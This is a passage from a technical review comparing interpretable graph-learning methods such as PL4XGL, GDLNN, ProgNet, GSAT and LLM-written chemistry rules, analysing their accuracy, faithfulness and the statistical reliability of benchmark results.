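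A user can therefore see exactly how much each pattern contributed to a prediction, but not why. Even someone who has read the whole vocabulary can't predict ProgNet's answer for a new molecule without running the network. Holding the context constant would turn ProgNet into a readable linear model, and the loss of accuracy would show how much the unreadable part adds. Jeon and colleagues don't report this test.

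### Two negatives on MUTAG

On MUTAG, the vocabulary has 23 programs, and ProgNet classified 11 of the test molecules as mutagenic. For ten of them, most of the evidence came from one program, the nine-atom pattern with eight blank atoms. PL4XGL also found this pattern.

Jeon and colleagues examine one of the molecules in detail. Only two of the 23 programs match it, and the nine-atom program makes by far the larger contribution. That program's alignment with "mutagenic" and its context are both negative, and their product is a large positive number. They regard this flexibility as a strength, because ProgNet isn't limited to adding a fixed amount whenever a program matches.

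The vector $h_P$ appears in both factors, so replacing it with $-h_P$ changes both signs and leaves every contribution to every class the same. Whether training produces two negative factors or two positive ones is therefore arbitrary, and the negative signs here don't show that the pattern is normally evidence against mutagenicity and that something about this molecule reverses it. The sign of one factor is informative only in comparison, for example if a program's context is positive for one molecule and negative for another.

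Jeon and colleagues also removed the nine-atom program from the vocabulary, and accuracy fell from 1.0 to 0.55, or about nine mistakes on a test set of about 20 molecules. With 11 mutagenic molecules in the test set, a classifier that always answered "mutagenic" would also score 0.55.

This is strong evidence that ProgNet depends on the program. Jeon and colleagues also conclude that the program captures "the essential evidence", but that conclusion depends on whether they retrained the network after removing the program. If they didn't, the result shows only that this network had learned to rely on the program, and a retrained one might have performed well with only the other 22.

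### GSAT: selecting edges instead of programs

ProgNet's closest neural rival is GSAT, which also tries to build the explanation into the prediction. Miao, Liu and Li (2022), in *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism*, start from the objection that post-hoc tools test a network on fragments it never learned to handle. GSAT trains the network on graphs with randomly missing edges, and learns which edges it can't do without:

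1. A GNN computes a vector for every node.
2. For each edge, a small network uses the vectors at its two ends to compute a probability $p$ of keeping that edge.
3. GSAT keeps or drops each edge at random, according to its probability.
4. The same GNN, with a different final layer, predicts the label from what is left.

Like DT+GNN, GSAT uses the Gumbel-Softmax to train through the random choices. Its training loss is the usual penalty for wrong predictions plus a penalty for each edge, multiplied by a constant:

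$$p \log\frac{p}{r} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-r}$$

Here $r$ is a target probability, which Miao and colleagues set to 0.7. The penalty is 0 when $p$ is 0.7, about 0.36 when GSAT always keeps the edge, and about 1.20 when it always drops it. If an edge doesn't affect the label, its probability can move towards 0.7 without harming the prediction. If randomly dropping an edge would harm the prediction, the benefit of raising its probability towards 1 outweighs the penalty. The explanation consists of the edges with the highest probabilities.

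Miao and colleagues prove that, under strict conditions, the ideal solution selects exactly the subgraph that determines the label. Apart from random noise, each label must correspond to one particular subgraph, and that subgraph to that label alone. This nearly holds in BA-2Motifs, where graphs in one class contain a house and those in the other contain a ring, but it can't hold for mutagenicity if molecules can be mutagenic for different reasons.

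In the GSAT paper's experiments, GSAT was very good at finding known patterns. The scores measure how well its ranking of edges separated those inside the known pattern from the rest, with 100 being perfect and 50 chance. With GIN as the underlying network, GSAT scored 98.7 on BA-2Motifs and 99.6 on a mutagenicity dataset where the known patterns were the NO₂ and NH₂ groups. The best of three post-hoc tools scored 92.5 and 62.2 respectively.

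Selecting edges reduced accuracy little or not at all. On HIV, GIN scored 76.7 without GSAT and 76.5 with it, on a scale similar to accuracy. On an artificial dataset with three classes and a misleading pattern planted in the training graphs, GSAT raised GIN's accuracy from 39.9% to 52.7%.

GSAT doesn't meet the definition of interpretable used for graph programs because nobody can read its decision procedure, although Miao and colleagues call it inherently interpretable. The same neural network selects the edges and uses them to make the prediction. The user gets a highlighted subgraph for each prediction, but no rule that applies to other molecules.

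### How faithful are ProgNet's explanations?

To compare ProgNet with tools that highlight subgraphs, Jeon and colleagues select the programs whose contributions to the predicted class exceed a threshold. They then delete nodes and edges from the graph until any further deletion would break a match with one of these programs. The table shows the resulting fidelity, the share of predictions that change (lower is better). The last column gives the best score among SubgraphX, OrphicX and GSAT. PL4XGL scores 0 on every dataset.

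| Dataset | ProgNet | Best of the three rivals |
|---|---|---|
| BA-2Motifs | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| MUTAG | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| PTC | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| NCI1 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| Mutagenicity | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| BBBP | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| BACE | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| PROTEINS | 0.40 | 0.56 |

ProgNet beats all three rivals on seven of the eight datasets. On BBBP it is slightly worse than each of them, but within the margin of error. The NCI1 score is also uncertain, at ±0.11 over five runs.

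The contributions can be exact even though up to 40% of predictions change in the fidelity test, because they describe the prediction for the full graph and fidelity tests the prediction for a smaller one. In the smaller graph, programs below the threshold, including all those with negative contributions, may no longer match. The GNN also averages over the fragment instead of the whole molecule, so a program that still matches can contribute a different amount, possibly with the opposite sign. PL4XGL avoids this change in contributions because its programs have fixed scores.

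PROTEINS is difficult for every method except PL4XGL. GraphChef's recipe for this dataset counted nodes of each type and ignored the edges. If the other models also rely on the overall size or composition of the protein, no small fragment could preserve their predictions.

GSAT found the planted shapes in BA-2Motifs almost perfectly in Miao and colleagues' test, yet its fidelity on that dataset is poor. Besides the limit on explanation size, its training may be part of the reason. With $r$ at 0.7, even unimportant edges are present about 70% of the time, so the network is rarely trained to predict from a small fragment alone.

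### Rules written by a language model

GDLNN and ProgNet get their programs from a search that knows nothing about chemistry. A language model has read a great deal of chemistry and can also write code. Zheng, Koh and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models for Scientific Synthesis, Inference and Explanation*, use both abilities in a system called LLM4SD. *Nature Machine Intelligence* has since published the work, according to Monash University's *Simulating scientists*, but the results below are from the 2023 preprint. LLM4SD works in four steps:

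1. Ask the language model, in the role of an experienced chemist, for 20 or 30 rules that help to predict a property, such as whether a compound crosses the blood–brain barrier. Typical answers are "molecular weight below 450" and "fewer than five hydrogen bond donors".
2. Show it batches of training molecules with their labels, written as text, and ask for three more rules per batch. These tend to concern structure, such as "contains a nitro group". The language model then removes duplicates.
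3. Turn each rule into a function that takes a molecule and returns a number or a category. Train a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote) or a linear model on the results.
4. Give the language model the prediction, the feature values and the importance of each rule, and ask it to write an explanation.

The first step serves the same purpose as the background knowledge Srinivasan and colleagues used in the 1990s, when people had to write the definitions of rings and nitro groups by hand. The rules can also use properties that GDL can't express, such as molecular weight, counts and the absence of a group.

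Zheng and colleagues compared LLM4SD with six GNNs given extra training on large collections of molecules, and with a random forest that used standard chemical fingerprints. AUC is the percentage chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one.

| Field | Tasks | Measure | LLM4SD | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physiology | 41 | AUC (higher is better) | 76.6 | 74.4 |
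| Biophysics | 2 | AUC (higher is better) | 83.4 | 81.7 |
| Physical chemistry | 3 | Error (lower is better) | 1.28 | 1.57 |
| Quantum mechanics | 12 | Error (lower is better) | 5.8 | 11.2 |

The halved error in quantum mechanics is the least informative figure, though it looks the most impressive. It averages 12 quantities measured in different units. LLM4SD did especially well on four of them, all closely related energies, and about as well as the average method on the other eight. A molecule's total energy depends largely on how many atoms of each element it has, which simple rules can capture.

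The physiology and biophysics results are more relevant here because they include BBBP, BACE and HIV. LLM4SD's lead is about two points in both fields. On BACE, however, the random forest with fingerprints did best, with LLM4SD close behind. A fingerprint is a list of 0s and 1s that records which small groups of neighbouring atoms occur in a molecule. It is much like GDLNN's list but needs no search. Jeon and Park didn't test GDLNN against fingerprints, so their results don't show whether mined programs make better features than fingerprints do.

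Rules from the language model's general knowledge and rules from the data complemented each other. In physiology, each set alone gave an AUC of about 72, and the two together gave 76.4. Zheng and colleagues also checked the rules for eight tasks against the scientific literature. About 91% of the rules inferred from data had a statistically significant link to the property, and 17% were significant but absent from the literature they searched. Such rules may be discoveries, but in a dataset of thousands of molecules even a weak link can be statistically significant.

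### How readable is LLM4SD?

LLM4SD's features are the easiest to understand in this line of work because each rule is a phrase that a chemist would use. But the random forest that combines them, like a TREE-G ensemble, has too many branches for anyone to follow.

LLM4SD's written explanation doesn't solve this. Zheng and colleagues give the example of phenelzine, an antidepressant that LLM4SD correctly predicts will enter the brain. The explanation lists phenelzine's polar surface area of 38.05 with an importance of 8.29%, and its two heteroatoms (atoms other than carbon and hydrogen) with 5.78%. But a random forest's usual importance scores describe the whole forest, not its decision about one molecule, so if these are the usual scores, every molecule would get the same percentages. The language model also wrote the text after the forest had made its prediction, so the text could be wrong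 about how the forest reached it.

### Evolving the code

LLM4SD never revises the rules it writes. *MolEvolve* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the language model inside a search. The model first proposes rules in words and translates them into Python functions that call RDKit, a chemistry library. If a function crashes, the model gets the error message and tries again. The working functions form the first set of features.

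From there, MolEvolve uses Monte Carlo tree search, which SubgraphX also uses to search for subgraphs. Each state is a set of features. The language model suggests changes to the set, and MolEvolve trains an ordinary model on the new features and scores it on validation data. Good scores direct the search towards similar sets. After 100 rounds, it typically ends with about 20 features. MolEvolve thus uses feedback from the prediction task to choose its programs, whereas ProgNet chooses its vocabulary without that feedback. However, MolEvolve may overfit to the validation set, since testing about 30 candidates per round involves about 3,000 comparisons in total.

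The table shows the results with GPT-4o as the language model. The first three rows give the AUC in percent. The last two give the error in predicting solubility in water (ESOL) and preference for oily solvents (Lipophilicity), where lower is better.

| Dataset | MolEvolve | GIN | Graphformer | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BACE | 78.8 | 73.3 | 77.0 | 63.5 |
| BBBP | 72.9 | 69.5 | 70.1 | 60.4 |
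| HIV | 76.8 | 74.5 | 77.9 | 55.7 |
| ESOL | 0.69 | 1.22 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| Lipophilicity | 0.82 | 1.55 | 1.24 | 1.11 |

MolEvolve beats both neural networks on every dataset but HIV, where Graphformer is about a point ahead. The networks may not be strong baselines, though, since even a plain decision tree beats both of them on ESOL and Lipophilicity. Chen and colleagues also don't compare MolEvolve with LLM4SD, which averaged an AUC of 83.4 on BACE and HIV in Zheng and colleagues' tests, possibly on different splits.

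The chemical knowledge in the first set of rules clearly improves the results. When the search started without it, the AUC on BACE fell from 78.8 to 75.0 with GPT-4o, and from 77.1 to 67.1 with Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller language model. All the language models in these experiments are much less capable than those available in late 2026, so newer ones may write better rules.

Twenty short functions are a reasonable amount to read, but their descriptions can mislead. MolEvolve's error check catches functions that crash but misses those that run and compute the wrong thing. A function described as counting nitro groups might miss some of them and still improve the predictions. To know what the model uses, a reader has to read the code, which requires knowing both chemistry and Python. GDL programs are less flexible, but every description in one has a fixed meaning. Readability also depends on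 the final model. Chen and colleagues tried their features with a single decision tree, which people may be able to follow, and with random forests and XGBoost, ensemble methods that people can't follow.

In *Enhancing Molecular Property Prediction with Knowledge from Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lai and colleagues, 2025), the language model produces the chemical knowledge and the code together. *M²LLM* (2025) combines rules like LLM4SD's with other views of a molecule, so only part of its representation is readable. In *Reasoning Language Model as Rule Finder*, a study of catalysts, one language model agent writes 5 to 15 rules about combinations of chemical groups and other agents criticise them. The agent must state in each rule whether the target value will be high or low, which makes the rule closer to a PL4XGL program than to a feature for a random forest.

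Outside chemistry, *Adaptive Graph-of-Islands Evolution for Automatic Feature Engineering with LLMs* (2026) searches for features written as Python functions, built from a fixed list of typed operations up to a maximum depth. Like GDL, these limits restrict what a program can do and make it easier to check. *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification* (2026) evolves plain-language descriptions instead of code, using a language model to propose changes and judge the results. Anyone can read these features, but they lack the exact definition that code would give them.

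## How much accuracy is lost, and where

PL4XGL gives the clearest measure of how much accuracy is lost by using readable programs, because a single GDL program decides each prediction. In the 2024 experiments, the loss ranged from zero to 15 points. Later results for GDLNN and ProgNet, which pass similar programs to a neural network, help to show where accuracy is lost.

### PL4XGL against the best network

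Jeon and colleagues compared PL4XGL with up to seven networks on each dataset. The table gives the best network's accuracy, in percent. A positive gap means the network did better than PL4XGL. ChebyNet and GraphSAGE are two more message-passing networks, and DGCN is a later design for heterophilic graphs.

| Dataset | Best network | Network's accuracy | PL4XGL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | GIN | 91.0 | 100.0 | −9.0 |
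| Cornell | GraphSAGE | 87.7 | 88.8 | −1.1 |
| BBBP | GraphSAGE | 86.6 | 86.8 | −0.2 |
| BACE | GIN | 80.9 | 80.9 | 0.0 |
| Tree-Cycles | ChebyNet, GraphSAGE | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| BA-Shapes | ChebyNet, GraphSAGE | 97.1 | 95.7 | 1.4 |
| Texas | ChebyNet | 87.7 | 83.3 | 4.4 |
| Cora | GIN | 86.7 | 80.0 | 6.7 |
| Pubmed | ChebyNet | 88.7 | 81.4 | 7.3 |
| Wisconsin | DGCN | 96.0 | 88.0 | 8.0 |
| Citeseer | ChebyNet | 79.1 | 63.8 | 15.3 |

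PL4XGL matched or beat the best of seven networks on five of the 11 datasets, and on BA-Shapes it classified only one fewer node correctly. The gaps slightly overstate the accuracy lost, because they are measured against whichever network did best on the test set, and nobody could have known in advance which one that would be. HIV is missing from the comparison because PL4XGL's search didn't finish. The networks scored between 96.4% and 96.9% on HIV, about what a classifier would get by always answering "inactive".

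On the web-page graphs, how PL4XGL compares depends heavily on the choice of network. GCN, GAT and GIN reached 64.0%, 49.6% and 56.0% on Wisconsin, at least 24 points below PL4XGL. These networks mix each page's words with those of the pages it links to, which usually belong to other classes, whereas a GDL program can test the page's own words separately. Only GraphSAGE and DGCN beat PL4XGL on Wisconsin, and DGCN's eight-point lead means it classified about two more pages correctly.

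All seven baseline networks beat PL4XGL on the citation datasets Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed, so PL4XGL is less accurate there whichever baseline it is compared with.

### Four losses in graph classification

The 2024 paper has results for only three graph classification datasets, and PL4XGL did well on all of them. In 2025, Jeon and Park tested PL4XGL and GDLNN on nine datasets, along with a plain perceptron that pools the features of a graph's nodes without message passing. The last column is GDLNN's accuracy minus PL4XGL's.

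| Dataset | Best of GIN, GCN and GAT | Pooled perceptron | PL4XGL | GDLNN | PL4XGL's gap | GDLNN's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENZYMES | 65.9 | 54.3 | 50.0 | 68.3 | 15.9 | 18.3 |
| PROTEINS | 72.8 | 71.7 | 62.1 | 68.1 | 10.7 | 6.0 |
| NCI1 | 81.3 | 77.8 | 72.7 | 83.3 | 8.6 | 10.6 |
| Mutagenicity | 81.0 | 80.1 | 76.9 | 81.1 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| BA-2Motifs | 99.8 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 | −0.2 | 0.0 |
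| BACE | 81.1 | 81.3 | 82.8 | 84.4 | −1.7 | 1.6 |
| BBBP | 84.4 | 83.4 | 86.3 | 88.2 | −1.9 | 1.9 |
| PTC | 62.3 | 49.4 | 67.6 | 68.8 | −5.3 | 1.2 |
| MUTAG | 94.0 | 93.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | −6.0 | 0.0 |

PL4XGL was less accurate than the networks on four datasets, and on all four it was also less accurate than the pooled perceptron, which can use only the kinds of nodes in a graph and not the links between them. On Mutagenicity, the perceptron came within a point of the best network. Missing complicated structures therefore can't fully explain PL4XGL's weakness on these datasets. PL4XGL also seems to make poor use of simple information about what a graph contains.

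### Three possible causes

PL4XGL could lose accuracy because of its language, its search or its prediction rule. GDL may be unable to express the pattern that determines the label, such as "more oxygens than chlorines". The greedy search may miss a good program. The prediction rule uses only the highest-scoring match, so it may misclassify a graph that the mined programs together could classify correctly.

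Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, formalise such losses by treating readability as a restriction on learning. The learner may choose only from a readable subset $H_I$ of the set $H$ of possible classifiers. The error of the chosen classifier then has two parts. Approximation error is the lowest error that any classifier in $H_I$ can achieve. Estimation error is the extra error from choosing a classifier using limited training data.

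Restricting the choice to $H_I$ can't reduce the approximation error, because $H$ contains every classifier in $H_I$. But it can reduce the estimation error, because a smaller set has fewer ways to fit chance patterns in the training data. A readable model can therefore be more or less accurate than an unrestricted one, depending on whether the estimation error falls by more than the approximation error rises.

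This analysis assumes that the learner finds the classifier with the fewest training errors. PL4XGL's search comes with no such guarantee, so a third term is needed:

$$R(h) = \underbrace{\min_{g \in H_I} R(g)}_{\text{approximation}} + \underbrace{R(\hat h) - \min_{g \in H_I} R(g)}_{\text{estimation}} + \underbrace{R(h) - R(\hat h)}_{\text{search}}$$

Here $R$ is the error rate on new data, $\hat h$ is the readable classifier with the fewest training errors, and $h$ is the one that the search returns. The first term includes the error caused by limits of the language and the prediction rule, and the last term includes the error caused by failures of the search.

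A ranked list of GDL programs can reproduce any labelling of a finite collection of different graphs. The list has one program for each graph, describing it in full, and ranks the programs from the largest graph to the smallest. Every graph matches its own program but none ranked higher, because a different graph of the same size or larger doesn't fit inside it. GDL is still limited because some patterns have no short list, and a list that describes every graph in full would be useless to a reader and unreliable on new graphs.

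### Same mining, different combination

PL4XGL and GDLNN mine their programs with the same algorithm and differ mainly in how they combine the matches, so comparing them is close to a controlled test of the prediction rule.

GDLNN improved on PL4XGL by 18.3 points on ENZYMES, 10.6 on NCI1, 6.0 on PROTEINS and 4.2 on Mutagenicity, but by no more than 1.9 on any other dataset. The four large gains are all on datasets where PL4XGL was less accurate than the GNNs, and on ENZYMES, NCI1 and Mutagenicity they close the whole gap. The programs mined for these datasets must already have contained enough information to match a GNN, even though they came from a limited language and a greedy search.

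Jeon and Park credit the improvement mainly to the neural layers, which can capture more complex patterns. Part of it may arise more simply, because PL4XGL gives priority to programs with high scores, and some of those scores are due to luck. A program that is right 60% of the time has an 8% chance of matching five training graphs without a mistake. Among hundreds of programs, quite a few will look better than they are, and a search for high scores favours them. The constant $\epsilon$ in the quality score reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

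Voting reduces the effect of luck. If 11 programs are each right 60% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 75% of the time. Real programs' mistakes overlap, so the benefit would be smaller, but it doesn't require complex patterns. ENZYMES should benefit most, because each of its six classes has only about 80 training proteins, so every score is based on few examples.

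The test's most important weakness is that the perceptron does more than replace the prediction rule. It can learn combinations of patterns that no single GDL program can express, so some of the gain may come from getting around the limits of the language. It can also make up for a poor search if twenty mediocre programs together classify as well as one good program that the search missed. The 18.3 points on ENZYMES are therefore the gain from combining programs, and don't show how much a better search would have added under the old rule.

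The two sets of programs may also differ, because the best $\epsilon$ for a perceptron may not be the best for PL4XGL, and because GDLNN keeps only its top $k$ programs.

GDLNN's accuracy may also have been lowered by training its perceptron on the same graphs used to find the programs, because the programs look more reliable on those graphs than they will on new ones. Finding the programs on one part of the training data and fitting the perceptron on another would avoid this, but would leave fewer examples for each step.

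### ProgNet and networks of equal size

ProgNet adds a GNN that adjusts how much each program counts. In the table, "size-matched" means the better of a GIN and a GCN that Jeon and colleagues retrained with parameter counts within 3% of ProgNet's.

| Dataset | Best of GIN, GCN and GAT | Best size-matched network | GSAT | ProgNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCI1 | 79.5 | 78.4 | 72.0 | 81.5 |
| PTC | 69.9 | 69.9 | 67.0 | 72.3 |
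| MUTAG | 93.0 | 92.0 | 87.0 | 100.0 |
| BA-2Motifs | 100.0 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| PROTEINS | 71.0 | 70.9 | 71.1 | 71.1 |
| BBBP | 86.5 | 86.7 | 87.2 | 86.7 |
| BACE | 81.4 | 79.4 | 78.1 | 82.8 |
| Mutagenicity | 79.1 | 79.8 | 73.6 | 79.7 |
| ENZYMES | 65.9 | – | 54.2 | 64.6 |

ProgNet was at least as accurate as the three standard networks on every dataset except ENZYMES, where it was 1.3 points behind. Its leads over the size-matched networks on MUTAG, BACE and NCI1 were larger than the margins of error. On four of the other five datasets, the difference was 0.2 points or less.

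Jeon and colleagues conclude that ProgNet's advantage comes from its programs, not its size. The comparison does rule out a larger parameter count as the explanation. But the search had already used the training labels to choose the programs, and the parameter count doesn't include that learning. Overall, mined programs plus a small network do about as well as a standard network, and a little better on some datasets.

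The ProgNet paper doesn't compare ProgNet with GDLNN. PL4XGL is deterministic, and its scores in the ProgNet and GDLNN papers are identical on every shared dataset except BACE, so the two papers probably use mostly the same splits. If so, their scores are comparable, and GDLNN beat ProgNet by 1.4 to 3.7 points on five datasets, while ProgNet beat GDLNN by 3.5 points on PTC and 3.0 on PROTEINS. The extra GNN doesn't seem to help in general.

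The network baselines' scores changed more between the two papers than the programs' scores did. On PTC, PL4XGL scored 67.6% in both papers, but the best network rose from 62.3% to 69.9%, so PL4XGL went from leading by 5.3 points to trailing by 2.3.

GSAT, which builds the explanation into the model, was 7.5 points less accurate than GIN on NCI1, although it had shown little or no loss on other datasets in its developers' own tests. PL4XGL, the more readable of the two explainable models, was more accurate than GSAT on five of the nine datasets, equally accurate on one and less accurate on three.

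### The loss on PROTEINS

On PROTEINS, GDLNN recovered 6.0 points but stayed 4.7 points behind the best network, and the pooled perceptron also beat it. Jeon and Park infer that pooled node features are useful for this dataset and suggest combining them with programs. ProgNet, whose GNN supplies pooled features, reached the networks' level.

GraphChef's readable recipe for PROTEINS suggests that this is not a limit of the language, even though GDL cannot compute the make-up of a whole protein. Under that recipe, a protein is *not* an enzyme if it has at least nine non-sheets and at least four sheets. GDL can express this rule as a program with 13 nodes and no edges. If sheets are numbered between helices and turns, no single interval covers the non-sheets, but ten programs are enough, one for each way to make up the nine from helices and turns. The catch-all can then label everything else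 an enzyme.

Trees of this kind averaged 71% in GraphChef's tests, about nine points above PL4XGL, though on different splits. A classifier that does about as well as the networks is therefore possible in GDL under the one-program rule, but PL4XGL's learning procedure doesn't find it. A likely reason is that PL4XGL never evaluates its list as a whole. The 13-node program makes many mistakes, so narrower programs with better training scores would outrank it.

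The only experiments that vary the search and keep everything else fixed use artificial data, and in them looking two edits ahead greatly improved accuracy. The search alone could also be reducing accuracy by many points on real data, but nobody has measured this effect.

### The loss on citation networks

Jeon and colleagues attribute the poor citation results to GDL's inability to express homophily. The other two causes could be just as important, since the single-edit search may not use citations at all.

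The prediction rule is also a poor fit for text. A paper's topic shows up in dozens of words, each of which is weak evidence. A neural network can combine the evidence from all of them, but PL4XGL uses only the words in a single program.

Training a perceptron on the words alone, with the same 80% of papers, would be a simple way to help separate these causes. If the perceptron beat PL4XGL by a wide margin, much of the loss would have nothing to do with citations. The 2024 paper has no such baseline, and Jeon and Park tested GDLNN only on whole graphs, so we can still only guess how much each of the three causes contributes to the loss in node classification.

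### Must readable models be less accurate?

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that simple models don't have to be less accurate than complex ones, though many researchers assume they do. Rudin says the two usually perform about equally well on structured data with meaningful features.

On data from a Florida county, a list of three rules based on age, sex and past offences predicted whether someone would be arrested again about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial system that uses more than 130 factors. In a project on failures in New York's electrical grid, the accuracy of different algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Readable models let the team spot errors in the data, and correcting them improved accuracy by much more. Standard benchmarks can't measure this benefit because their data never changes.

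The theoretical argument is about the Rashomon set, the set of all models nearly as accurate as the best one. If this set is large and varied, it probably includes a simple model. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019), which Rudin co-wrote, measures the set's size by the Rashomon ratio, the share of all models under consideration that belong to the set. The paper also gives conditions under which simpler models of equal quality exist.

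Rudin (2025) argues in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that this is to be expected when labels are noisy. Noise makes complex models generalise badly, which pushes people towards simpler classes of models, where a larger share of the models are about equally good. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) supports the claim about simpler classes with 19 datasets, on which that share fell as decision trees and linear models became more complex. The argument requires enough noise, and simple models must be able to approximate complex ones. Rudin accepts that it may apply less where the input determines the label, as in recognising a chair in a photograph.

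Rudin also warns against judging a class of models by one search method. Leo Breiman, who helped to invent the decision-tree program CART, gave trees an A+ for interpretability but only a B for prediction. Rudin replies that the B is a grade for CART, which builds trees greedily, and that better trees may have existed all along. When a greedy method such as PL4XGL does badly, it is hard to tell whether the cause is the search or the class of models.

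*The Price of Interpretability* (2019) reports that many practitioners hesitate to give up the accuracy of black boxes and prefer to explain them afterwards. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) defends that choice with an example. A black box reached a slightly higher AUC (0.917) than a readable model that adds up one curve per feature (0.900), and explanations of the black box preserved most of its accuracy.

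*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) accepts that readable models can often match the accuracy of less readable ones, but points out that this takes a lot of specialist work. The trade-off is then between readability and effort. Rudin agrees that the effort can be considerable, but thinks it is worthwhile when the stakes are high.

### The two views and the graph results

*Disciplining Deliberation (2024)* defines a trade-off between accuracy and readability as a case where no accurate model is readable. By that definition, an accuracy gap between PL4XGL and a GNN doesn't establish a trade-off, because another readable model might match the GNN's accuracy.

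The PROTEINS results fit Rudin's account well. GIN, GCN, GAT and the pooled perceptron work in different ways, but all scored between 71% and 73% in Jeon and Park's experiments. We would expect such similar scores if the Rashomon set were large, and a short rule about counting nodes appears to belong to it. PL4XGL's gap of 10.7 points on this dataset therefore comes from failing to find a good readable model, not from readability itself.

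The Mutagenicity results are better evidence that readability itself reduces accuracy. PL4XGL reached 76.9% and GraphChef's pruned trees 74%, while the best networks reached about 81%. The two readable methods use different languages and learn in different ways, so a fault in one search can't explain both results. This still isn't proof, because neither method is guaranteed to find the best model of its kind.

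Dataset size may also affect the accuracy gap, though the evidence is weaker. In the 2025 results, PL4XGL beat the networks on the two smallest datasets, MUTAG and PTC, and lost on the two largest, NCI1 and Mutagenicity. We would expect this from Dziugaite and colleagues' analysis, since more data reduces estimation error but not approximation error. However, ENZYMES and PROTEINS don't fit the pattern, as both are fairly small but have the largest gaps. If the pattern is real, benchmarks with a few hundred graphs make readable models look better than they would with more data.

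Rudin's condition about meaningful features fits only some of the results. PL4XGL was ahead on BBBP and BACE, where each atom has nine chemical features, and behind on NCI1 and Mutagenicity, where each atom has only a code for its element. But it did worst on ENZYMES, where each node has 19 features.

On Mutagenicity, keeping the black-box network and explaining it afterwards gives an extra four points of accuracy, but the explanations from SubgraphX often can't reproduce the network's prediction. GDLNN avoids the loss of accuracy but weighs its programs in a way nobody can read.

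A readable way of combining the programs might avoid both problems, and existing tools could test this. GDLNN's lists of program matches are structured data with meaningful features, and Rudin expects simple models to do well on such data. Rudin and others have developed algorithms that find the best small decision tree or rule list for it, or list all the good trees. Thousands of programs might be too many for these algorithms, but ProgNet's selection method could shorten the list first. If a tree with ten questions reached 81% on Mutagenicity, PL4XGL's loss there would come from how it chooses and ranks its programs. If even the best such tree scored well below that, the case for a real trade-off between readability and accuracy would be much stronger, at least for programs mined in this way.

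## How far the accuracy figures can be trusted

Many of the accuracy gaps between readable models and networks amount to a few test items, because the datasets are small and only a tenth of each goes into the test set. PL4XGL's published scores also come from a single split of the data. The baselines have problems too, some of which make the gaps look too large and others too small.

### Twenty molecules

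MUTAG's test set has about 20 molecules, so one mistake costs five points. PL4XGL made none, but a weaker classifier could manage that by luck. If a classifier's true accuracy is $p$ and the test molecules are a random sample, it gets all 20 right with probability $p^{20}$. That is 36% for a true accuracy of 95%, and 12% for a true accuracy of 90%. The usual 95% confidence interval ends where this probability falls to 2.5%:

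$$p^{20} = 0.025 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 0.025^{1/20} \approx 0.83$$

A perfect score is therefore compatible with a true accuracy of about 83%. GIN, the best network on MUTAG, averaged between 91% and 94% in the three papers that tested PL4XGL, which puts it one or two molecules behind. If PL4XGL and GIN were equally accurate and disagreed on two molecules, PL4XGL would be right about both a quarter of the time.

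The split may also be easy. Müller and colleagues' GIN, a smaller network, averaged 88% over ten splits of MUTAG, and the TREE-G ensembles reached 91.1%. An easy split raises every method's accuracy, so it doesn't bias the gap in a known direction, but it makes differences between methods harder to detect.

The table gives margins of error for the real datasets in Jeon and Park's experiments, based on the same reasoning. The margin is $1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$ for accuracy $p$ on a test set of $n$ items, except for MUTAG, where accuracy is 100% and the formula would give a margin of zero. The last column shows the accuracy gap between PL4XGL and the best network as a number of test items.

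| Dataset | Test items | Margin of error for PL4XGL (points) | PL4XGL's mistakes compared with the best network's |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENZYMES | 60 | ±12.7 | 10 more |
| PROTEINS | 111 | ±9.0 | 12 more |
| NCI1 | 411 | ±4.3 | 35 more |
| Mutagenicity | 434 | ±4.0 | 18 more |
| BACE | 151 | ±6.0 | 3 fewer |
| BBBP | 204 | ±4.7 | 4 fewer |
| PTC | 34 | ±15.7 | 2 fewer |
| MUTAG | about 20 | 17, downwards only | 1 fewer |

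These margins are for PL4XGL alone. The uncertainty of a gap between two classifiers depends on $d$, the number of test items that exactly one of them gets right. If the classifiers are equally good, chance typically produces a difference of about $\sqrt{d}$ items. On Mutagenicity, PL4XGL makes about 100 mistakes and GIN about 82. If their mistakes are unrelated, $d$ is about 145 and chance would typically produce a difference of about 12. The actual difference is 18, or 1.5 times as much, which could be chance. The ratio is 1.7 for ENZYMES and PROTEINS and 2.9 for NCI1, so only NCI1 passes the usual threshold of about two. None of PL4XGL's leads on real data has a ratio much above one.

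This calculation is pessimistic. Some molecules are hard for every method, so real mistakes overlap, which makes $d$ smaller and the evidence stronger. The loss that GraphChef's trees showed on Mutagenicity over ten splits also points to a real gap.

The web-page graphs provide even weaker evidence. The scores on Texas and Cornell are consistent with test sets of only 18 pages. If so, PL4XGL's lead on Cornell, 88.8% against 87.7%, amounts to 16 correctly classified pages against an average of 15.8.

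### Plus or minus 0.0

Jeon and colleagues print a 95% confidence interval, calculated from five training runs, beside every accuracy. For PL4XGL the interval is always ±0.0, because PL4XGL uses no random numbers and learns the same programs every time. A network starts each run from different random weights, so its score varies slightly. The ±0.0 is correct as a measure of variation between training runs, but it doesn't measure how much the accuracy depends on which molecules were in the test set. On MUTAG that uncertainty is up to 17 points.

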